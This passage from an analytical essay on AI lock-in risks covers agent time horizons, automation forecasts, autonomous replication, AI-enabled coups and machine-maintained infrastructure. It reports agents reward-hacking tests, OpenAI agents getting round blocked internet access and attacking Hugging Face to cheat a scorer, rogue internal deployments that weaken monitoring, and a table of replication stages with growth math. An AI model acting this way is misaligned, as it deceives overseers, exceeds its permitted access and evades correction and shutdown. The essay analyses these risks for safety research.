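| Working year, 50% | 7.0 | 28 months (July 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |
| Working month, 80% | 5.4 | 22 months (January 2028) | 38 months (May 2029) |
| Working year, 80% | 9.0 | 36 months (March 2029) | 63 months (June 2031) |

Errors in the starting value matter less than errors in the growth rate. If Claude Mythos Preview's true horizon was 32 hours, the 50% dates move four to seven months earlier, the length of one doubling. An error by a factor of 2.3 moves them by five to eight months. But a doubling time of seven months instead of four delays the year-long task by 21 months.

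The calculation also assumes that the trend holds for tasks over a hundred times longer than those it started from, and that a year-long project differs from a day-long one only in length. Growth could speed up if AI improves AI research, or slow down if developers cannot keep increasing their spending as quickly.

There is some evidence that AI development is speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. It foresaw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks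 changed several times during the investigation.

Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but other inputs may have.

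Staff estimates are even harder to interpret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, far above the measured gain in the company's overall pace. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, nevertheless thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. METR's conclusion supports that date less than the headline figure suggests, because METR was told that the gains came mainly from AI assisting researchers.

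### How test tasks differ from real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions, and usually come with an automatic check of the result. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that a program cannot score. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when a program checked the result. Its testers lacked an experienced employee's context, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer.

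The subject matter is narrow too. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied a similar method to other activities, such as self-driving and using a computer, and found exponential trends there as well, but with time horizons of very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

A 50% success rate is also far too low for most unsupervised work. On the illustrative curve for Claude Mythos Preview, an agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 10 minutes. That figure is a guess based on the curve's shape. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and that a few faulty tasks could badly distort the result.

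METR (2026) reported in June that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model broke the rules. In one task, the model used exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. An institution that supervised such agents with automatic checks could receive reports of success for work the agents had not done.

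OpenAI's figures on its own research avoid some of these difficulties, because they concern tasks its researchers actually gave to agents. Naam read the first figures, covering January to July 2026, as roughly flat. But in the newer figures, from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' unaided success rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

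Fitting METR's type of curve to those figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon barely rises, from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because each curve has only two points and the 80% values are well outside the measured range. Still, the same data can support a claim of either rapid or slow growth, depending on which horizon is used.

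Naam also puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 16 minutes, after raising it to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. His estimate for Google is about 9 minutes. Projections from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Some of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of worker, since an expert who knows the project may finish up to ten times faster than METR's testers. If real-world horizons doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only 20 months. Naam's stronger objection is that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than that, so the gap is widening.

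The iXBT news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that its researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and that their choices may change as agents improve. If researchers now delegate harder work, the success rates understate progress. The same report says that OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind its recent GPT-6 models, though some pre-training researchers had developed ideas jointly with an agent.

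### Forecasts of AGI and automated research

Forecasts of when AI could replace people more broadly range from 2027 to the middle of the century. OpenAI has a target date for an automated AI researcher. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's ratings of its own research, in which the share of work led by its Claude models rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, discussed her expectations in an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. She came third out of 413 participants in a contest to forecast AI developments.

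Surveys and forecasting sites provide the other dates. Fifty-nine leaders and thinkers in AI safety answered survey questions in February 2026, before a summit on existential risk. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives forecasts from a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests. The Metaculus forecasts are as of July 2026.

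| Forecaster | What would have to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, November 2026 | AI does nearly all of Anthropic's AI research | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher (a company target) | March 2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Cotra | AI outperforms the best human experts at any remote computer task | Early 2030s |
| Metaculus | The first general AI system, under a stricter definition | October 2032 |
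| AI safety leaders | AI could fully automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy | Median 2033 for a 50% chance, 2030 for a 25% chance |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. As Naam describes it, the scenario had AI completing software tasks that take a person more than a year by the end of 2027, about half a year earlier than the four-month trend above implies. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, have since revised their forecasts, and each is very uncertain. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 2027, and a 90% chance only by 2195. Lifland's dates were 2028 and 2165.

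Different definitions account for part of the spread. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the hardest one. The safety leaders could ignore the hardest 10% of roles, but their definition includes physical work. One respondent said their answer would be one to three years earlier if the question covered only computer jobs. Some uses of "AGI" are looser still. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggesting that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about September 2026, when the company launched GPT-6 Astra.

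Survey forecasts also depend on who answers. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on AI safety and attend a summit about it. A larger survey in 2023 reached 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The middle half of their median dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. But publishing AI research does not necessarily make someone good at forecasting AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

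Cotra attributes much of the remaining disagreement to which period of history people use for comparison. Economists who expect slow change point out that the richest economies have grown by about 2% a year for a century or more, and that neither electricity, cars nor computers lastingly raised that rate. Those who expect faster change look back thousands of years, to when growth was perhaps 0.1% a year, and see it accelerating as larger populations produced more ideas. This feedback between population and ideas might resume if AI could do all the work of producing more AI.

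A more immediate disagreement is whether progress on tasks with automatic checks will carry over to other work. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. This method is harder to use when a good result is difficult to define or takes years to appear, as with choosing a research direction. Todd's date depends on AI overcoming this difficulty soon, and METR's November results on judgment are evidence against assuming that it will. But poor judgment in current models is weak evidence about 2033, because Cotra and many of the safety leaders already allow several more years for progress.

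### Running an institution is a different test

Most of the work of running an institution for years consists of short jobs that machines could repeat or pass to one another. On a factory farm, these jobs include feeding animals, ordering supplies and paying bills. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Written records can carry information from one job to the next, and frequent resets might even help to keep the agents' goals stable. For such routine work, agents may not need a time horizon of a year.

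Reliability is harder to do without. If an institution's agents make one critical decision every day and get 99% of them right, its chance of getting through a year without a serious mistake is 0.99<sup>365</sup>, or about 3%. If a second system caught 99% of the mistakes in time, the chance would rise to about 96%, but this improvement disappears if both systems fail for the same reason. An institution also needs to recover from the mistakes it misses, and METR's time horizons do not measure that ability separately.

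Some work would involve new problems each time, such as a disease spreading through the farm, a supplier collapsing, or opponents finding a weakness in the security system. Nobody could write an automatic check for such a crisis in advance, and the right response might not become clear for years. The evidence on judgment is therefore more relevant to lock-in than the evidence of success at long programming tasks. METR's agents also work without an opponent trying to make them fail, whereas a regime facing resistance would have to expect one.

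If an organisation still needs people for a few essential functions, those people could stop it by refusing to work, even if AI does everything else. OpenAI's agents, for example, succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. People also continued to direct Anthropic's research as its progress sped up, perhaps to twice the earlier pace.

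Forecasts of broad automation are therefore a better guide to this condition than METR's trend alone. Their dates may be too late, because a regime could simplify its activities, accept poor service, and abandon work it could not automate. The dates may also be too early, because a machine can do a job better than people and still fail too often to be left unsupervised for decades.

Fully automated AI R&D would make a long delay less likely. Cotra thinks uncontrollably powerful superintelligence might arrive a year or less after AI automates AI research. If so, machines that were far from able to run an institution when they took over AI research could acquire the missing judgment and reliability soon afterwards. They would still need [computing resources](When AI agents could copy and sustain themselves) and physical equipment that people could not simply withhold.

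## When AI agents could copy and sustain themselves

If an AI system runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can stop it by shutting them down. This would not be enough if the system had already started copies of itself elsewhere. *Autonomous replication* means that an AI system obtains computing resources, runs copies of itself on them and keeps those copies running without human help.

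### The stages of replication

Copying a file is easy, but a copy matters only if it runs, stays running and can make further copies. To achieve this, an agent would have to get through five stages, and people could interfere at each one.

| Stage | What the agent needs | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the model files | Its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces | Security at the company that keeps them |
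| Obtaining computing power | Chips with enough memory to run the model | Identity checks at cloud companies, security on other people's machines |
| Paying for it | Income above its running costs, or machines whose owners have not noticed it | Fraud checks and frozen accounts |
| Starting a working copy | Software, tools and instructions that let the copy act | Monitoring for unfamiliar programs |
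| Surviving removal | Staying hidden, or replacing lost copies faster than people remove them | Investigators, and owners who switch machines off |

The first stage is no obstacle for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its files. An agent based on a private model could also start an open one to continue its work. The new system would not be an exact copy, but *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) would still count it as part of the same population if it could help add more members. Copied weights that nobody is running would not count.

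### What tests of replication have found

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 20 tests covering separate components of replication, such as passing financial companies' identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud company. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%.

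The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. The institute considers them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because its tests are simplified and the models would really have to complete every stage in order without being noticed.

If an agent had a 60% chance of passing each of the five stages, independently of the others, it would complete all of them 0.6<sup>5</sup> ≈ 8% of the time. With ten separate attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 55%. But more attempts don't help if there is a stage the agent always fails, and a failed attempt may alert the people who can shut it down.

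Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made a much stronger claim in December 2024, that AI had already crossed a red line by copying itself. They reported that two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, had produced working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials respectively. However, the models started with their own files and a computer able to run them. The experiment showed that they could start a copy, but it did not test the stages where people have the most opportunity to intervene.

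*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes two harder tests. In the first, an agent manages a service under changing demand, and the test checks whether it replicates itself to keep up. In the second, an automated process regularly shuts down services to free resources, which adds a threat of removal, though a routine process is a much weaker threat than people searching for a particular agent.

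Air, Reworr and colleagues (2026) write in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that even people with few resources may soon be able to release self-replicating agents. They argue that each generation of models brings replication on cheap hardware closer, and that containment will become much harder once agents can do this.

The UK AI Security Institute has found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves. Air and colleagues note that agents have attempted it in controlled tests, but usually in response to something specific in the situation. These findings are reassuring about accidents in the near term, but they are of little use in predicting when replication will become feasible, because a person could instruct an agent to do it.

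METR has also analysed what might happen if replicating agents escaped human control. *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an automated summary by PulseAugur, says METR thinks it would probably be impractical for authorities to shut down hidden clusters of such agents. METR still gave low priority to a separate danger threshold for replication. It preferred to test general autonomy and the ability to adapt, which an agent would also need for many other dangerous activities.

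### When a population of copies would grow

Suppose each copy creates an average of *R* new copies before people remove it or its money runs out. The number of copies grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if *R* is below 1. Epidemiologists use the same measure to judge whether a disease will spread.

For agents that pay their own way, let *w* be a copy's daily income, *c* its daily running cost, *F* the cost of founding another copy, and *L* the average number of days before someone removes it. A copy saves *w* − *c* each day, so it can found another every *F*/(*w* − *c*) days. Over its lifetime, it founds

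*R* = *L*(*w* − *c*)/*F*

In a hypothetical case, a copy earns $60 a day, costs $50 a day to run, and needs $200 to start another. It saves $10 a day, so it can start a new copy every 20 days. If copies last 30 days on average, each starts an average of 1.5 others (*R* = 1.5). If each copy is also equally likely to be removed on any day, a population of 1,000 would grow to about 440,000 in a year. If people instead removed copies after an average of 15 days, *R* would be 0.75 and about two copies would be left after a year.

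| Case | Daily income | Daily running cost | Cost of founding a copy | Average life | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $60 | $50 | $200 | 30 days | 1.5 |
| Faster removal | $60 | $50 | $200 | 15 days | 0.75 |
| Lower income | $55 | $50 | $200 | 30 days | 0.75 |
| Larger model | $60 | $55 | $220 | 30 days | 0.68 |
| Computing at half the price | $60 | $25 | $100 | 30 days | 10.5 |

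In the starting case, a copy keeps only a sixth of its income, so small changes in income or cost have large effects on *R*. A model that costs 10% more to run has less than half the *R*, unless it is also more capable and earns more as a result. Halving the price of computing multiplies *R* by seven, which is why Air and colleagues' point about cheap hardware matters so much.

No population could keep growing at the rate in the first row for long. At $60 a day each, 440,000 copies would need to take in about $26 million a day. They would compete with one another for paid work or for victims to defraud, and would become much easier to notice. Income per copy and average life would therefore fall as the population grew, until *R* fell to 1 or below.

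Very small populations can also die out by chance. With *R* at 1.5, a single copy and all its descendants have a two-in-three chance of eventually disappearing, because people may remove the first few before they copy themselves. If there are ten copies and people find them independently, the chance that all ten and their descendants disappear is about 2%.

### How cooperation could create a threshold

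Agents that take over machines without permission pay no rent, so their growth depends on how often they succeed. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, each agent tries once per period to add new members. If an attempt succeeds with probability *q*, a success adds *κ* members on average, and a fraction *μ* of the population disappears each period, then *R* = *κq*/*μ*. As long as agents work separately, *R* does not depend on population size.

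Crawley and Tanaka then suppose that the agents share their discoveries and make one joint attempt. The chance of success now rises with the number of agents, *N*:

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)(*N*/*N*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−*β*</sup>

*p*<sub>0</sub> is the success rate that testers measured with *N*<sub>0</sub> agents, and *β* is the gain from collaboration. In the paper's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, a 20% success rate would keep the population steady, and *β* is 0.035. *R* is 0.5 for 16 agents, reaches 1 at about 463, and would be about 1.4 for 10,000. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see a shrinking population and might wrongly conclude that a larger one would shrink too.

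The threshold is very sensitive to *β*, which nobody has measured for this kind of task. Halving *β* to 0.0175 raises the threshold from 463 agents to about 13,400. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not claim that any existing population is near such a threshold. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem but has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16.

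The result also assumes that a joint success adds members in proportion to the existing population. This might hold if the agents found a way into machines that each agent could then use separately. If a success instead yielded a fixed number of machines, losses would eventually catch up with additions and the population would stop growing. Crawley and Tanaka recommend that laboratories increase the number of agents gradually in controlled conditions and measure how their abilities change.

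### Unauthorised agents at OpenAI in 2026

Agents at OpenAI worked together without permission on a large scale between May and July 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces this to 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed and left a note in a shared software store, asking other agents for it. Others found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had used the store to reach the internet, although OpenAI had meant to block their access.

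Heavy agent activity crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it, which erased the messages. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the next day agents set up a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used this board by 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and ran code on 41 of the worker systems that process its datasets.

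METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could cheat on their assigned test. They were not trying to secure their own survival. They also depended on OpenAI for new members, which had launched tens of thousands of agents for the tests and added more batches on 10 and 11 July. By the morning of 12 July, many runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply.

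The agents therefore recruited one another, but only from a supply that people provided. Recruitment can make a population grow in Crawley and Tanaka's model. OpenAI's public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), mentions no agent copying its own weights or running itself on outside hardware. This does not rule out that an agent did so, but it means the incident is not known to include a complete case of autonomous replication.

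The incident is better evidence that a project can outlast the agents working on it. The agent that started the main board designated a successor, which then assigned work to hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the software store and used it to regain administrator access. No single agent had to keep running, because new agents could read what the old ones had written.

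It also shows that removal is much easier for someone who controls the machines. In the first hours of 20 July, after an alert the day before, OpenAI's staff shut down six groups of programs the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work with the main model family and had locked its weights. OpenAI found and shut down one remaining version on 29 July.

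Noticing the problem took far longer. An OpenAI team saw some of the message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test, but decided they did not need to stop it. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests, and says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In the model, better monitoring would lower *R* by shortening *L*.

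### Hidden agents inside an AI company

Agents might not need to leave a company to persist. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* defines a *rogue deployment* as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR examined agents inside AI companies and judged that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. Starting one is easier than making it robust against people trying to find it.

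In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (August 2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, wrote in a personal capacity that the most advanced agents would probably be able to keep a covert deployment running inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. She thinks such agents could bring newer, more capable models into their group, weaken the company's monitoring, and eventually control its operations.

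Her six-month forecast covers only the first of these steps. The later ones depend on the company continuing to supply computing power and handing over more of its work without discovering the deception. The OpenAI agents made little effort to hide from people, so the ease with which staff removed them is weak evidence of how easily staff could remove agents that tried to hide. But OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring and isolated its test systems more thoroughly, so future agents would face stronger defences.

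### Hard to recall but still dependent on people

Replication alone would not cause lock-in, because even a rapidly growing population of copies would run on machines that people own, power and can switch off. If people stopped running data centres and replacing failed chips, even well-hidden copies would stop.

Replication could still make agents very hard to recall. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it could not directly switch off copies on machines in dozens of countries, and some of the machines' owners would not know the copies were there. People would have to find and remove copies faster than the agents made new ones, until none were left.

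In the starting case above, this means cutting a copy's average life from 30 days to less than 20. If the population had already reached 440,000 when people cut the average life to 15 days, they would need about two years to remove nearly all the copies, and any they missed could start multiplying again once the search ended. Cutting it to five days would shorten the work to about three months. Early action would help even more, because it would leave far fewer copies to find.

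Governments could shorten this by ordering data centres to shut down, but that would also interrupt the hospitals, banks and other services that rely on them. Governments might prefer to tolerate a small population of copies that did little visible damage, much as societies tolerate some computer viruses. The copies could then persist for years.

Such a population might not keep its original goal, because agents could give new copies different instructions or replace the model with a better one. The selection of values that Hanson describes would then favour versions that earned more money or hid better.

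The main danger of locked-in suffering is that a population of AI agents could survive until other technologies made it less dependent on people. Meanwhile, agents with a harmful goal, or a person who controlled them, might gather money, influence and access to more machines. People could still remove the agents, but this would get harder as the agents gained control over the people or systems responsible for removing them.

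## When rulers could enforce their will without human cooperation

A regime could also lock in suffering with AI that always obeys its owners. If AI could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a ruler would no longer need those people's cooperation. Human workers would still run the power stations but would find it much harder to rebel.

### How refusal limits rulers

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to reverse Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. They had plenty of weapons, but too few people were willing to use them. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

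Rulers' need for human cooperation limits what they can do, and AI could weaken this check long before it replaced every soldier. A ruler who needs 1,000 enforcers instead of 100,000 can pick the most loyal 1% and pay each of them a hundred times as much from the same budget. Ruling without broad cooperation would therefore become gradually more feasible as the number of people a regime needs falls.

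Workers could still strike, but strikes succeed partly because police cannot arrest everyone and some officers sympathise with the strikers. For generations, slave owners and the Soviet labour camps forced people to work. Skilled work is harder to coerce, because an engineer can work slowly or hide a fault that no guard would recognise.

### Caplan on stable totalitarianism

A totalitarian government demands complete obedience from the population and uses surveillance and mass violence to get it. *Stable totalitarianism* is totalitarian rule that lasts for many centuries or longer. Bryan Caplan wrote a chapter on the possibility for a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks. In highlights from the chapter on Econlib (2005), he asks whether the main totalitarian regimes were inherently short-lived or ended early by luck. If it was luck, later dictators could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

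Caplan's answer depends on succession, the problem of replacing leaders with others who still believe in the system. A regime with freer rivals has to let its future leaders learn from the outside world or fall dangerously behind, but that contact can make them lose faith in the system, as he thinks happened in the Soviet Union. He concludes that the most dangerous technologies are those that help solve the succession problem, and that the greatest political danger is movement towards a world government, which would have no freer rivals.

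AI could help with both halves of this dilemma. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* describes a dictator who leaves an AI system in control of the army, surveillance and cybersecurity, instructed to keep pursuing the same goals after the dictator's death. Error correction could help keep those goals constant. The system could also study foreign technology, so the regime wouldn't have to send its future leaders abroad, although what the system learned might still change its goals. North Korea suggests that a regime can survive succession even without AI, since the Kim family has passed power from father to son twice.

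On Econlib (2008), Caplan quotes his own estimate, which he admits involves guesswork, of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism arising over roughly the next century at below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. It gives a dictator a 5% chance of success if stable totalitarianism is possible and the dictator attempts it. The total below 1% therefore implies a chance below 20% that stable totalitarianism becomes possible and someone attempts it.

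These estimates are closer than they look, because Caplan's 5% over a thousand years would be about 0.5% per century if the risk were spread evenly. But if the risk depends on a particular technology, most of it would come soon after that technology arrived. Caplan's figure is also weak evidence about AI. He made the estimate in the 2000s, and 80,000 Hours later introduced him in an interview as "pretty sceptical" that AI would bring extreme, rapid change.

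Caplan also warns that fear of other catastrophes could be used to justify a world government that later turns totalitarian. 80,000 Hours agrees that this is a serious risk, but thinks preventing some catastrophes may require strong international institutions. It does not claim to know how to balance the two risks.

### How a small group could seize power

A group has to gain power before it can make its rule permanent. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy, and they describe three ways this could happen.

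A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to one person instead of to the law. Or the leaders of an AI company could build *secret loyalties* into their systems. A military robot might pass every security test, enter service, and later obey its makers instead of its commanders. A few officials or executives could also keep exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to gain power until they could stage a coup.

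The capabilities that matter most for exclusive access are weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, all at a level beyond the best human experts. The first route instead requires AI that can do the ordinary work of an army and a civil service, which is in some ways harder to achieve. A brief advantage in hacking might be enough to take over a government, but keeping control for decades requires machines that can reliably do thousands of routine jobs.

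### When the capabilities could arrive

Automated surveillance already exists on a large scale. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that police in Xinjiang, in western China, were using a system that combined data from sources such as checkpoints and phones to flag people for investigation. Officers still had to visit homes and make arrests.

Language models could automate much more of the surveillance. In 1989, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of about 16 million. If each person spoke 16,000 words a day and a model could read a million words for 15 cents, reading everything they said would cost about $38,000 a day, or $14 million a year. Recording and transcribing the speech would cost more, and the model would make mistakes, but the number of informers would no longer limit how much the state could monitor.

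Machines are much further from replacing soldiers and police. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. People controlled those machines remotely, and a remote operator can refuse an order as a soldier can. Once a person has chosen a target, some drones in that war can follow it by themselves over the last stretch of the flight. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the leading models were not reliable enough for such weapons.

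The best sign that this check is disappearing would be a fall in the number of people who must agree before a government can use force against its own citizens. The check stays largely intact if a thousand drones need a thousand pilots, but nearly disappears if one officer can control them all. Killing people from the air may be easier to automate than searching homes or making arrests. If so, the first regimes to depend on machines might be more violent than later ones, because they would have few other ways to impose their will.

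AI has barely begun to replace officials. In September 2025, Albania named an AI system, Diella, minister for public procurement, though the prime minister remained responsible for it. Officials do much of their work on computers, so forecasts for remote and non-physical work are a reasonable guide to when AI could do most of what officials do. These forecasts range from the early 2030s (Cotra) to around 2050 (the Forecasting Research Institute's experts). The AI safety leaders' median forecast of 2033 could also cover much of policing.

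AI may become competent before it becomes reliably obedient. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were capable hackers, but OpenAI had not authorised the attack. A ruler would be taking a great risk by giving similar systems control of an army. One reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued on the forum LessWrong that a person attempting such a coup would make it very easy for disloyal AI to seize power, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and would have few people to control it.

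Even so, this kind of regime could become feasible years before machines can keep running without people. It could buy chips, use the existing power grid and leave mining, farming and repairs to human workers. Its AI would need to do only the jobs where people's refusal to work would most threaten the ruler.

### When tyranny becomes a suffering risk

Most tyrannies, however terrible, would not count as s-risks. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, but the suffering of one country over a few years is far too small. A tyranny would have to last much longer, affect many more beings, or make their suffering much worse to qualify.

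In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. Such people could cause s-risks if they gained access to transformative AI or to software emulations of human brains. A sadistic ruler with that technology could make victims suffer for far longer than a human body can survive.

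MacAskill argues that people with these traits, though rare, could be overrepresented among absolute rulers. If 1% of people have severe malevolent traits and are ten times as likely as anyone else to become absolute rulers, they would make up about 9% of absolute rulers. The true multiplier is uncertain, partly because historians often infer dictators' personalities from their atrocities, so using those personalities to explain the atrocities is circular. Holding absolute power might also make people crueller.

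Automation would make a ruler's character matter more. A sadistic dictator who depends on human staff has to find people willing to carry out each atrocity, but one with obedient machines would not. Althaus and Baumann propose developing better measures of malevolent traits. The reference entry *Risks from malevolent actors* also lists two of their technical proposals, avoiding AI training environments that encourage such traits and choosing people who score low on them for brain emulation.

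Machine enforcement could also make some cruelty unnecessary. In *The totalitarian threat*, his chapter for the 2008 book, Caplan writes that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power and used most of it to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A ruler with willing AI servants would have less reason to remake the population by force, but also less reason to keep people healthy or content, since fewer of them would be useful.

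Indifference could cause suffering on a larger scale than sadism. If a world government ruled 8 billion people at a time, with an average lifespan of 75 years, about 110 billion people would live under it over a thousand years. At the 2020 rate, factory farms would kill 70 trillion land animals in that time, more than 600 times as many. Most farmed animals live only weeks or months, so the gap in years of life would be much smaller. If digital minds can suffer, a regime that used them as workers could affect far more beings.

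Democracies also run factory farms, so this suffering does not depend on tyranny. But under a tyranny, opponents of factory farming would lose the ordinary political means of ending it. A single ruler who had a change of heart could abolish it overnight, unless they had already left an AI system to enforce fixed instructions.

Threats between powerful regimes are a further danger. A government might threaten to torture a rival's captured citizens, or digital copies of them, unless the rival gave way. Human officers might refuse to carry out such a threat, so replacing them with obedient machines would make it more credible and therefore more tempting to use. If the rival still refused, no one in the chain of command would be left to prevent the torture.

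### Why such a regime might not last

A regime that controlled only one country would still face outside pressure. Rivals could invade, cut off its chip supply, or show its citizens that people elsewhere lived better. 80,000 Hours nevertheless suggests that the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the distant future may be for a totalitarian group to gain control of one of today's great powers and entrench itself. Nuclear weapons could deter invasion, and other countries might find it easier to trade with the regime than to confront it. If every major power became a similar tyranny, the regime's citizens would have no freer society to compare with their own.

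Conflict within the ruling group might be harder to prevent. Somebody has to decide whose orders the AI follows, maintain its software and hold the passwords that allow changes. A plotter might need to win over only a few engineers to control an AI army, rather than the many officers needed to control a human one. A ruler could divide control among several people, but each would then have some power to block orders, which would restore part of the check that automation removed.

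The regime would also depend on its remaining workers. It could punish individual strikers, but it could not kill or imprison most of the people who ran its power grid without losing the electricity its machines needed. Workers with rare skills would have the most bargaining power, especially if they could coordinate in secret. The regime would therefore have a strong reason to spend its early years automating their jobs too.

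## When machines could build and repair their own hardware

A regime whose soldiers and police are machines would still rely on the people who run power stations and replace broken chips. To last without them, it would need machines that can do this work and build their own replacements. Forecasts of when that will be possible range from the early 2030s to never.

### What would fail if people stopped work

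Electricity would probably fail first. After a blackout in August 2003 shut down more than 265 North American power plants, a power engineer writing as Una guessed that most of the US and Canada would lose power within 24 hours if most of the grid's staff suddenly disappeared. Una estimated that many coal plants would shut down within 12 to 18 hours, because they typically need an operator to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours. Gas pipelines would lose pressure in one to three days. Nuclear plants might run for up to a week and hydroelectric dams for weeks, but failures elsewhere could bring down the network that connects them.

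This was an informal guess in the question-and-answer column The Straight Dope, answering a reader's question about zombies. Data centres often have their own generators (Practical Engineering, 2022), but those eventually run out of fuel.

AI could do much of a control room's work without robots. Una thought that operators with enough warning could split the grid into separate islands, run reactors for perhaps a year or more before refuelling, and keep dams going until an essential part failed. After that, people or robots would have to move fuel and replace parts.

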